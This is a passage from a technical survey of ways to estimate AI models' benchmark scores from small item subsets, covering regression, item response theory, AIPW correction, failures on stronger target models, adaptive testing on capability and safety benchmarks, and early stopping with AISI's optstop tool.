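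In Zhang and colleagues' averages, regression reduces the gap roughly as much as doubling the number of items. The gap was 2.9 points for 50 items with regression and 3.3 for 100 random items. At the next size, 100 items with regression and 200 random items both had a gap of 2.1 points. The paper concludes that random sampling with twice as many items beats every one of these methods, but these averages don't support that for the smallest subsets. The regression takes only seconds to compute if the source results already exist.

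An average gap also understates how wrong a single estimate can be. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, an average gap of 2.9 points means a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to tell a score in the sixties from one in the eighties, but not to separate two similar models.

All these figures are for target models drawn from the same pool as the source models. When the targets are clearly stronger than the source models, most of the methods do worse than simply averaging scores on a random sample of questions.

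### Whether selection or prediction does the work

Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of items matters little compared with the prediction method. Bowyer and colleagues agree that a better regression improves most methods, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, but also found a better way to choose items.

Their selection method scores items on relevance and redundancy. It measures both using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An item is relevant if its results share a lot of information with the models' full scores, and redundant if they share a lot with the results on items already in the subset. The procedure starts with the most relevant item and keeps adding the one with the highest ratio of relevance to average redundancy. In the ten-item example, it might start with item 1. It would then add item 5, which is equally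 relevant and shares no information with item 1, rather than item 2, which is just as relevant but completely redundant.

Bowyer and colleagues make the prediction with kernel ridge regression, which can account for pairs of items as well as single ones. In the example, the term −2*x*₁*x*₅ means that passing both items adds less to the expected score than the sum of their separate effects.

With 30 source models, this combination had the lowest errors and the best rank correlations of the methods they compared, whether the subset contained 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. For subsets of 10%, their averages over seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks allow a closer look at what each stage contributes. The last column follows from Kendall's tau:

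| Choice of items | Prediction | Average gap | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | plain average | 2.80 points | 11.5% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | ridge | 1.93 | 11.2% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | kernel ridge | 1.86 | 10.0% |
| Relevance and redundancy | ridge | 1.79 | 8.9% |
| Relevance and redundancy | kernel ridge | 1.54 | 8.2% |
| tinyBenchmarks | IRT mixture | 1.85 | 10.2% |
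| Anchor Points | weighted average | 3.77 | 12.8% |

Replacing a plain average with ridge regression on a good random subset removes almost a third of the gap but barely changes the order of the models. Choosing items by relevance and redundancy, with the same regression, shrinks the gap only slightly, from 1.93 to 1.79 points, but cuts the share of misordered pairs by a fifth.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, give a theory of sampling error that helps explain the difference. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so a random subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. If any two models' results have a correlation of *ρ* across items, this common shift has a standard deviation of about √*ρ* times the standard error of one model's score, no matter how many models are tested. With 50 items, 70% accuracy and a correlation of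 0.3, the standard error is 6.5 points and the common shift is typically about 3.5 points.

Regression can remove much of this shift, because the source models also score higher on the easy subset than on the full suite. But the shift had little effect on the ranking, since it moved all the models in the same direction. Ranking the models more accurately requires items that reflect the differences between them. Regression is therefore the better starting point for an evaluator who wants an accurate score, while choosing the items well helps more with ranking.

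The best items also depend on how the benchmark is scored. Bowyer and colleagues chose coding problems using models' success on a single attempt, then predicted the chance that at least one of up to 64 attempts would succeed. Their selection method tends to favour problems of medium difficulty, which may be easy when a model has 64 attempts. With subsets of 10% and 15% of the problems, those chosen by Anchor Points, combined with regression, gave better predictions than those chosen by their method.

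A new model family had less effect. When Bowyer and colleagues left one developer's model family out of the source set, their method's average gap on six benchmarks stayed at 1.5 points, while the gap for tinyBenchmarks rose from 1.8 to 2.1.

### How many source models IRT needs

Psychologists developed the standard tools for item response theory (IRT) to analyze exams in which many people answer a modest number of questions, but AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than models. In a five-dimensional version of IRT, each question has six unknown numbers, and an evaluator with 18 source models has to estimate them from 18 right-or-wrong results.

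Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how badly this affects the estimates. They simulated results based on six widely used benchmarks, so that they knew the true abilities and item parameters, and compared four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster tools could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one, because the models on a leaderboard tend to form clusters.

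Results from real models are similar. Bean and colleagues fitted IRT to 300 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and predicted the scores of the 95 newest. When they used only the filled-in answers, without the correcting mixture, their predictions were off by an average of 6.2 points when the targets took 0.25% of the items and 8.1 points when they took 2%. Random error would have shrunk with eight times as many items, so most of the error must be bias. Some of that bias probably arose because the targets were newer than the source models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where targets and source models came from the same pool, the average error for the same kind of estimate fell from 3.5 points with 50 items to 1.3 with 200.

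Because of the mixture, tinyBenchmarks avoided the worst of this. In Bean and colleagues' test, its gap fell from 3.5 points to 2.5 as the sample grew to 2% of the items. But the gap for a plain random average fell from 4.2 to 1.4, so at that size the IRT method gave a worse estimate than the plain average.

### With only a few source models

Bowyer and colleagues found that their selection method also performed poorly when they reduced the number of source models from 30 to 15, because it could no longer identify the informative items. Ling and colleagues designed a method, BestRand, that needs only five source models, which they call probes. The probes don't have to be run on the full suite.

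To choose *k* items, the evaluator draws a random pool of 4*k* items and runs the probe models on them. The evaluator then draws 128 random subsets of *k* items from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The target model is run on that subset, and its unweighted average score is the estimate. This makes an unusually easy or hard subset less likely.

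Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 44 text benchmarks, giving every method that needed source models the same five. With 5% of the items, BestRand had an average gap of 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 for random sampling, 4.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 7.2 for Anchor Points. Zhang and colleagues had found tinyBenchmarks more accurate than random sampling, probably because they had at least 60 source models. When Ling and colleagues added more source models, the methods that learn from past results improved and roughly caught up with BestRand.

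BestRand's gain over random sampling is modest once the compute for the probes is included. Running five probes on a pool of 20% of the items takes as many attempts as one full evaluation. A random sample would need about a third more items to reach the same average gap, and those extra items amount to less than 2% of the full suite per target model. If probes and targets take the same compute to run, BestRand saves compute overall only after more than 50 target models. That number is much lower if the probes are small models that need little compute or if their results already exist.

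### Choosing items by their content

A new or private benchmark may have no past results. Bean and colleagues' method, Scales++, uses the text of the items instead. They had GPT-4o rate each item from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science. They then grouped items with similar demands and kept one from each group. To predict the full score, they combined a weighted average with an estimate of how the target's success depends on each kind of demand.

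They tested it on the Open LLM Leaderboard's 28,659 items, again with the 95 newest models as targets:

| Items taken | Random | tinyBenchmarks | Scales++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% (about 71) | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% (about 143) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% (about 286) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% (about 573) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ beats random sampling by a full point with 71 items, but from 143 items on the two are about level. Its ratings need about 18 times fewer model calls than running 300 source models on every item, as Bean and colleagues stress, but they still took 16 calls per item, or nearly 460,000 in total. An evaluator could skip the ratings and get a smaller gap with 143 random items than Scales++ has with 71. If all calls cost the same, the 72 extra calls per target model would add up to the cost of the ratings only after more than 6,000 target models. A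 variant that uses less compute has a small network predict the ratings. It took less than 20 minutes for the whole leaderboard and had gaps of 3.6, 2.4 and 2.3 points at the first three sizes.

The benefit was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions with no public item-by-item results. Bean and colleagues ran six models on the full set, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the items, the average gap was 3.5 points for Scales++ and 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the gaps were 2.9 and 3.2. Six models is a small sample, but as before, most of the gain came at the smallest sizes.

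Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, dropped the ratings too. They turned each question and its answer or grading data into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so that similar items have similar lists. Then they chose the subset *A* that maximises

> Σ*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ*

where *wᵢⱼ* is the similarity between item *i* in the full suite and item *j* in the subset. Every item in the suite counts through its closest match, so the best subset leaves no large group of items without a near neighbour. Finding the ideal subset would take too long, but adding the most useful item at each step is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total.

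Yao and colleagues applied this method to more than 61,000 items from 35 recent benchmarks, with results from 18 frontier models. With subsets of 70 to 200 items, the method preserved overall scores better than twelve others, some of which used the models' results to choose items. Methods that ranked items one at a time, for instance by difficulty, tended to take too many from a single benchmark. IRT estimates from so few models were unstable. The new method also used some past results, since the researchers used 12 of the models at a time to tune how many neighbours each item could have.

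An accurate overall score from such a subset can hide errors in its parts. If the subset overstates a model's coding score by 5 points and understates its maths score by 5, the errors cancel in the average. Yao and colleagues also measured the error within each of five areas, and their method was again the most accurate. But 200 items spread over 35 benchmarks average fewer than six per benchmark, far too few to report a score for any one of them.

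## Why small sets fail on models stronger than those used to build them

Methods that learn from past models' answers work only if the target model passes and fails items in roughly the same pattern as the source models. Bean and colleagues call this a "fragile assumption". It tends to hold when the target resembles the source models and fail when the target is much stronger. Using a reduced suite on targets that differ from the source models is *extrapolation*, and evaluators of new frontier models do it routinely.

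### How a new model breaks the pattern

Suppose a full suite has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones. The source models pass between 20 and 60 of the easy items and none of the hard ones, so their scores range from 20% to 60%. An evaluator picks ten easy items that separate these models well and finds that each one a model passes corresponds to about six percentage points of its full score.

A new model passes all 60 easy items and 30 of the hard ones, for a true score of 90%. It passes all ten selected items, so the rule predicts 60%. Another new model passes all the easy items but only five hard ones, for a true score of 65%. The rule again predicts 60%, the highest score it can predict for any model. No source model passed a hard item, so their results on the easy items can't be used to predict which new models will.

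Drawing the items at random doesn't solve this if the evaluator still uses regression to predict the full score. Say a random draw of ten gives six easy items and four hard ones. Every source model failed the four hard items, so those items can't explain differences between the source models' scores, and ridge regression gives them a weight of zero. Each easy item a model passes then adds about ten points to its predicted score. If a new model passes all six easy items and three of the hard ones, its plain average is 90%, but the regression predicts 60%.

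A model can also break the pattern without being stronger. If it passes 30 easy items and 30 hard ones, its score of 60% is within the source models' range, but the rule predicts about 30%. Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that answer complicated questions but fail simple ones. They thought a major change in architecture or training data might produce such models.

Real benchmarks usually show a milder form of this problem. Bowyer and colleagues' selection method favours items that about half of the source models pass, and a much stronger model may pass nearly all of them. Their regression also pulls predictions towards the middle. Even when the target and source models came from the same pool, it tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. They advise against using their subsets on models much better or worse than the source models.

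### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with 110 image-recognition models and ImageNet, a set of 50,000 labelled photographs. When they drew the source models from the whole range of accuracy, ridge regression on a random sample more than halved the error of a plain average. When they drew source models only from those below 80% accuracy, regression still beat the plain average on targets similar to the source models, but its predictions became much worse for targets above 80%.

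They ran a larger version on all 19 of their benchmarks. On each one, the weakest half of the models supplied the source models and the strongest 30% were the targets. These are the average estimation gaps over 100 repeats, in percentage points:

| Choice of items and prediction | Targets from the same pool, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
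| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The plain average ignores the source models, so its gap barely changes. Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 subsets, which had the smallest gap in the same-pool test, did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Using four times as many items only reduced its gap from 12.8 points to 11.1, so most of the gap is bias.

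tinyBenchmarks holds up better, probably because its estimate includes a weighted average of the target's real answers. Its IRT model also lets the chance of passing every item rise with ability. Still, none of the earlier methods consistently beat a plain average of random items, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 source models and subsets of 10% of the items. They also tried a milder version, in which the source models came from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest half. The targets were again the top 30%. The last two columns follow from Kendall's tau:

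| Choice of items and prediction | Gap, same pool | Gap, sources from weakest 70% | Gap, sources from weakest half | Pairs in wrong order, same pool | Pairs in wrong order, sources from weakest half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Relevance and redundancy, kernel ridge | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 8.2% | 24.5% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
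| tinyBenchmarks | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 12.8% | 15.7% |

Their own method went from the smallest gap to the largest. It put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, probably because strong models pass most of the same selected items, which leaves little to tell them apart. The ranking would have stayed the same if the regression had underestimated every strong model by the same amount.

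This is only a partial replication, because Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard results that Zhang's team had already processed. They mostly retested the methods, not the data. Anchor Points did only slightly worse than a plain average in the first experiment but far worse in the second, while regression failed badly in both. A model's strength also seems to matter more than who made it, since leaving out a developer's whole model family had hardly affected Bowyer and colleagues' method.

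### Measuring how similar two models are

To study the cause, Zhang and colleagues calculated how closely each target's pattern of right and wrong answers matched those of the source models. For one target and one source model, the similarity is

> (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

where *o* is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance. If the models' accuracies are *p* and *q*, then *e* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The target's overall similarity is the average over all source models.

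If a target model has 80% accuracy and a source model has 60%, they would agree on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of the items by chance. If they agree on 74%, their similarity is (0.74 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.41, on a scale where 0 means unrelated results and 1 means identical results.

This similarity measure partly reflects differences in strength between models. Models with 80% and 60% accuracy must disagree on at least 20% of the items, so their similarity can't be higher than 0.55, even if the stronger model passes every item the weaker one passes.

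Nearly all the prediction methods made larger errors on less similar targets, while the plain average did not. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for scores near 50% being harder to estimate from a sample. For ridge regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 is weak, so low similarity is a reason for caution but a poor predictor of the error in a particular estimate.

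### Correcting predictions with the target's own answers

Zhang and colleagues found one method that beat the plain average on stronger target models. It adapts *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which statisticians use when some data are missing.

The evaluator runs the target on *n* items drawn at random from the *N* in the full suite, then fits a regression in which each example is a sampled item, rather than a source model as before. The inputs are the source models' results on that item, and the output is the target's result. The fitted regression captures which source models the target resembles, and the evaluator uses it to predict the target's result on every item in the suite.

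These predictions may be too high or too low on average. The evaluator can check this on the sampled items, where the real answers are available. Let *s* be the target's real average on the sampled items, *c* the average prediction for the same items, and *u* the average prediction for the unseen items. The predictions for the sampled items are off by *s* − *c* on average. If the predictions for the unseen items are off by the same amount, the target's average on those items should be about *u* + *s* − *c*. The full score combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

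> (*n*/*N*)*s* + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*)(*u* + *s* − *c*)

This simplifies to

> *s* + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*)(*u* − *c*)

Suppose the target takes 50 of 1,000 items and gets 60% right. The average prediction is 0.66 for the unseen items and 0.62 for the sampled ones, which suggests the sample was about four points too hard for this model. The estimate is 0.60 + 0.95 × (0.66 − 0.62) = 0.638, or about 64%.

The general method weights each observed result by the inverse of its chance of being observed (its "propensity"). Here every item has the same chance, so the weighted average is the plain average. The predictions "augment" this average.

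Bad predictions do limited harm because only the difference between *u* and *c* matters. If every prediction is ten points too high, both averages rise by ten points and the estimate stays the same. If the regression learns nothing and predicts 0.6 for every item, the difference is zero and the estimate is the plain average. Even if the predictions vary in ways unrelated to the target's answers, *u* and *c* differ only by chance, and less so as the sample grows. Such an estimator is *consistent*, meaning that it converges on the true value with more data. This depends on drawing the items at random, because the average error on hand-picked items may be quite different from the error on the rest.

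Good predictions are still necessary for AIPW to improve on the plain average. It reduces the variance by a share of up to

> *ρ*²/(1 + *n*/*N*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the predicted and real results. With 50 of 1,000 items, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by 47% and the standard error by 27%. A correlation of 0.3 cuts the standard error by only 4%. When the target is unlike the source models, their results are a poor guide to its own, so the correlation falls and most of the gain disappears.

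The measurements fit this. With 50 items, AIPW reduced the gap by an average of 30% when targets came from the same pool and by 13% when they were stronger. For the stronger targets, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, with a gap of 4.0 points against 4.6. With 200 items, the reduction for stronger targets fell to 2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the *n*/*N* in the formula, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even on their smallest benchmark, which has 277 items, going from 50 to 200 lowers the formula's result by less than a third.

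In the replication, AIPW had a gap of 2.9 points on the strongest targets, compared with 3.1 for the plain average, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Evaluators may do better to run more items. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a smaller average error than a plain average of 100, but the plain average had the smaller error for the targets least similar to the source models.

### The case for prediction on familiar models

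Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) call splitting models by score "an artificial stress test" in *DISCO*, and consider it more realistic to build the subset from older models and test it on newer ones. Their method picks the items on which source models disagree most, then estimates the target model's score from the probabilities it gives each answer option. With 382 source models from before 13 January 2024, the method estimated newer models' MMLU scores from 100 items with an average error of 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for a plain average of random items.

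A newer model isn't necessarily much stronger. Rubinstein and colleagues got almost the same rank correlation with a random split as with a split by date (0.986 and 0.987), which suggests that the newer models differed little from the older ones. Maia Polo and colleagues reported an average gap of about 2 points on recent models, but the models in their MMLU illustration had all come out within three weeks of each other. Both teams accept that larger changes in models would reduce accuracy, and both suggest updating with newer source models.

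In *Learning More from Less*, a different team, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), found a smaller benefit when they split models by date. They drew ten source models from the 30 oldest on each of five benchmarks and gave the newer models 30 items. The average gap was 6.0 points for random sampling, 4.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.0 for their own method, RepCore, which chooses items using the source models' internal activations.

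Many everyday evaluations involve targets close to the source models. Bowyer and colleagues designed their method for uses such as tracking a model during training and comparing variants that aren't at the frontier. A developer may also want to compare prompt formats or settings for one model, or check that an update hasn't made it worse. The same-pool results apply to these uses, and regression can greatly reduce the number of items needed.

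Some of these uses can require extrapolation. The last checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in a training run may be much stronger than the first, so early checkpoints alone are poor source models for the whole run. An update can also damage one skill and leave the rest intact. If the subset has few items on that skill, the predictor will fill in the missing results using the pattern it learned from the source models, which will hide the damage.

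### How to tell whether a target is too different

An evaluator can test a prediction method using only existing results before running the new model. They set aside the strongest source models, build the subset and predictor from the weaker ones, and check how well these predict the scores of the models set aside. The gap in strength between the two groups should match the gap expected between the new model and the best source model. If the new model might score 15 points above the best source model, the evaluator should build the subset and predictor only from models that score at least 15 points below those set aside.

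Once the target has taken the reduced suite, three checks can show whether it is unlike the source models:

- **Its score on the sampled items.** If it scores higher than every source model did on the same items, the predictor has no examples of models that strong.
- **Items that every source model failed.** Passing several of these means that the target can do things the source models couldn't. A model that solves 30% of such items has a 97% chance of passing at least one out of ten. Methods that select informative items leave them out, so the evaluator has to add some at random.
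- **Its similarity to the source models.** The evaluator can calculate this on the sampled items and compare it with how similar the source models are to each other. With 50 items, the agreement between two models has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points, so only a large difference means much.

If the items are a random sample, the evaluator can also compare the regression's prediction with the plain average. At 90% accuracy, 50 items give a standard error of about 4 points. If the average is 90% and the regression predicts 60%, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. A small disagreement doesn't show that the prediction is right, because the plain average is also imprecise.

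Adding newer source models helps only if the source models still vary in strength. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues used only strong source models, RepCore's average gap was 9.2 points, compared with 5.5 when they used only weak ones and 4.9 when they used a mixture. The evaluator therefore shouldn't replace all the old models with the latest ones.

When the checks suggest extrapolation, the evaluator can use the plain average or AIPW instead, if the items were drawn at random.

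## Adapting the questions to the model and stopping early

All the methods described so far choose their items before the target model answers anything, so a short test may consist mostly of items that a strong model was bound to pass. An adaptive test picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, so a strong model soon gets harder items and a weak one gets easier items. The evaluator can also stop the test once the estimate is precise enough, whether or not the items are chosen adaptively.

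### How an adaptive test works

*Computerised adaptive testing* comes from educational exams. It needs an *item bank*, a set of items whose difficulty and discrimination the evaluator has already estimated from source models' results, using item response theory (IRT). The test itself is a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the target's ability, usually the average of the source models.
2. Choose the unused item that is most informative about a model of that ability.
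3. Run the target on the item and grade the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose 0 is average ability and one unit is about one standard deviation among the source models. The target passes an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and the estimate rises to about 0.5. The target fails the next item, which has difficulty 0.5, and the estimate drops to about 0.2. As answers accumulate, the estimate changes less with each one.

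Step 2 relies on *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one answer narrows down the ability. In the two-parameter model, an item with discrimination *α* has information *α*²*p*(1 − *p*), the formula that metabench also uses. With difficulty *b* on the same scale as ability *θ*, the chance of passing is

> *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *b*)))

If an item has a discrimination of 2 and its difficulty matches the model's ability, *p* is 0.5 and the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the model is two units stronger, *p* is 0.982 and the information is 4 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.07. The model is almost certain to pass, so the evaluator learns little when it does.

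Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires total information of 25, from either 25 well-matched items of this kind or about 350 that are two units too easy. High discrimination helps only when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. Two units away, an item with a discrimination of 1 contributes 0.10, which is more than the more discriminating item contributes at that distance.

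The test keeps matching item difficulty to the model's ability, so most models pass roughly half of their items, and their raw percentages can't be used to compare them. The evaluator has to report the ability estimate instead, or use the IRT model to convert it into a predicted full-suite score.

### Results on capability benchmarks

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built item banks for five benchmarks from the leaderboard results of more than 3,000 models. Their method, ATLAS, picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type. It runs at least 30 items, then stops when the standard error falls to a set threshold or after 500 items. With a threshold of 0.1, it needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a commonsense test.

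A random sample is a harder baseline to beat than the full suite. These are the average estimation gaps for full-suite accuracy, with ATLAS at a threshold of 0.2:

| Benchmark | 100 random items | ATLAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 4.9 points | 5.1 points with 37 items |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.1 | 2.4 with 30 |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 | 2.1 with 30 |

So adaptive choice matched random sampling with about a third of the items. That saving is much smaller than the 90% that Li and colleagues report relative to full benchmarks.

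The standard error also understated the real error on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. If a test stops at a standard error of 0.1, the ability estimate should be off by about 0.08 on average, but it was off by about 0.16. The standard error calculation assumes that the IRT model is correct, and a single ability probably doesn't capture everything that makes models' answers differ.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive test for tracking models during training. They calibrated it on 102 models and tried it on saved checkpoints of six others, using six benchmarks. With 50 items per benchmark, their measure of the noise between successive checkpoints was 19.1 for random sampling and 6.5 for the adaptive test. Scoring random items with IRT reduced the noise only to 15.7, so most of the improvement came from the choice of items.

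They also tested whether a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that covers the same skill. In this test, IRT scoring reduced the error more than adaptive choice did. With 50 items, the average error was 15.2 places for plain random sampling, 11.1 with IRT scoring, and 8.8 when the items were also chosen adaptively.

An adaptive test can measure a model better than the full suite does. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so an adaptive test rarely selects them. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. The adaptive result may therefore differ from the full-suite score because some of the full suite's labels are wrong.

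Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the estimate of the model's performance reached a fixed precision. For one model, this took about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway. A test of any fixed length would have used more items than necessary early on or too few midway.

If only the ranking matters, the evaluator can stop even sooner. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) ranks several models at once on tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. The method gives the next item to a model whose order relative to a neighbour in the ranking is still uncertain, with priority to models that are cheap to run. It stops when the order of every neighbouring pair reaches 95% confidence or when the budget runs out.

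With about 20 items per model, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.62 for random sampling of the same number of items. The method's confident orderings were correct 99% of the time, but it called 51% of all pairs ties, twice as many as the full evaluation did. The 95% confidence level applies to each pair separately. Five models have four neighbouring pairs, so the chance of at least one false ordering can reach nearly one in five.

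These savings don't include the resources needed to build the item bank. Balkır and colleagues calculate that theirs saves enough to make up for this after roughly 70 evaluations, if the alternative is running the full suite each time. It takes more evaluations if the alternative is a random sample that ranks the models equally well, because the saving per model is smaller.

### Results on safety benchmarks

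Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Most test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it refuses harmless ones or whether its answers are true. The researchers built short tests using results from three quarters of the models and tried them on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits.

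They found that the suite measures several traits rather than a single one called safety. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across benchmarks, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging scores from these three benchmarks would partly cancel out the trait they share.

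They therefore built a separate fixed test of 25 items for each factor and compared it with 25 random items:

| Factor | Error relative to random items | Rank correlation with full results | Same, random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | 24% lower | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 15% lower | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 3% lower | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Adaptive tests of about ten items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with errors 18% to 34% lower than those from ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the full cost. Most of that saving comes from using so few items rather than from choosing them adaptively. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 15 to 23 random items would be as accurate and still cut the cost by more than 90%. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

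Even 192 models is a small sample for estimating discrimination, and an adaptive test tends to select the items whose discrimination was overestimated. To measure the overestimation, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated them in the other. On AdvBench, another test of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, the true standard error would still be about 1.5 times the calculated one, so a test that stops at a calculated standard error of 0.2 would have a true one of about 0.3.

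Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method of Hofmann and colleagues to results from six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. They repeatedly held out ten models and measured how many adaptively chosen items they needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. That standard is loose, because with ten models the correlation is still 0.93 when one model is ranked three places too high.

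| Benchmark | Items in full | Spread of discrimination | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 0.93 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

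The spread is the standard deviation of the items' discrimination divided by the mean. Spagliardi and colleagues propose it as a rule of thumb for when adaptive testing is worthwhile. An adaptive test can select the best items when a few separate models far better than the rest, but selection helps little when all items are about equally good.

The rule holds only loosely. SimpleSafety had the smallest spread, yet adaptive choice helped a lot. HarmBench had a moderate spread, and adaptive choice didn't help at all. SafetyBench had a large spread, but the adaptive test beat random sampling only at small test sizes and fell well behind it at larger ones, possibly because only 19 models were left to calibrate the benchmark's 11,435 items.

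In the table, adaptive selection needed only six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items, a saving of 99.9%. But 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93 on the same benchmark, so adaptive selection saved at most a few dozen items compared with random selection. The two safety studies disagree about HarmBench, where only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a benefit. They used more models and measured errors in scores as well as ranks, so the benefit may depend on the models and the purpose of the evaluation as much as on the benchmark.

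### Stopping early without an item bank

New benchmarks, including many for dangerous capabilities, have no item bank. AISI built an open-source tool called optstop for these benchmarks. It only determines when to stop testing and does not select the best items.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) explains that optstop tracks uncertainty at two levels: repeated attempts at one item, and all the items in a group, typically one model on one benchmark. For each, it calculates a *credible interval*, a range that should contain the true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97%. Optstop skips an item's remaining repeats once that item's interval is narrow enough, and skips everything left in the group once the group's interval is narrow enough. Because items end up with different numbers of attempts, the group estimate comes from a hierarchical model, which pulls the estimates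 for items with few attempts towards the group's average.

Either of two rules can end the sampling:

- **Precision.** The interval is narrower than a threshold, which was 5 percentage points in Pilditch's tests.
- **Stabilisation.** The interval has almost stopped shrinking. optstop fits a straight line to its recent widths and checks that the slope is close to zero.

An interval can stabilise while it is still wide, so the evaluator should report its width along with the score.

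Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a short run of failures makes the estimate look precise. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so a 5-point threshold acts as a 1-point threshold. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. The run stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard, and after 910 attempts with an estimate of 0.8% with it. But he had set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10%, instead of the default 1%. Since 2.7% is above the default limit, the default settings might not have prevented the early stop.

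The evaluator also has to put the items in random order, because the method treats early items as typical of later ones. If a benchmark orders its items from easy to hard, a model may pass the first hundred, and optstop will stop with a narrow interval around a score that is far too high. AISI's testing framework, Inspect, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default.

### How much early stopping saves

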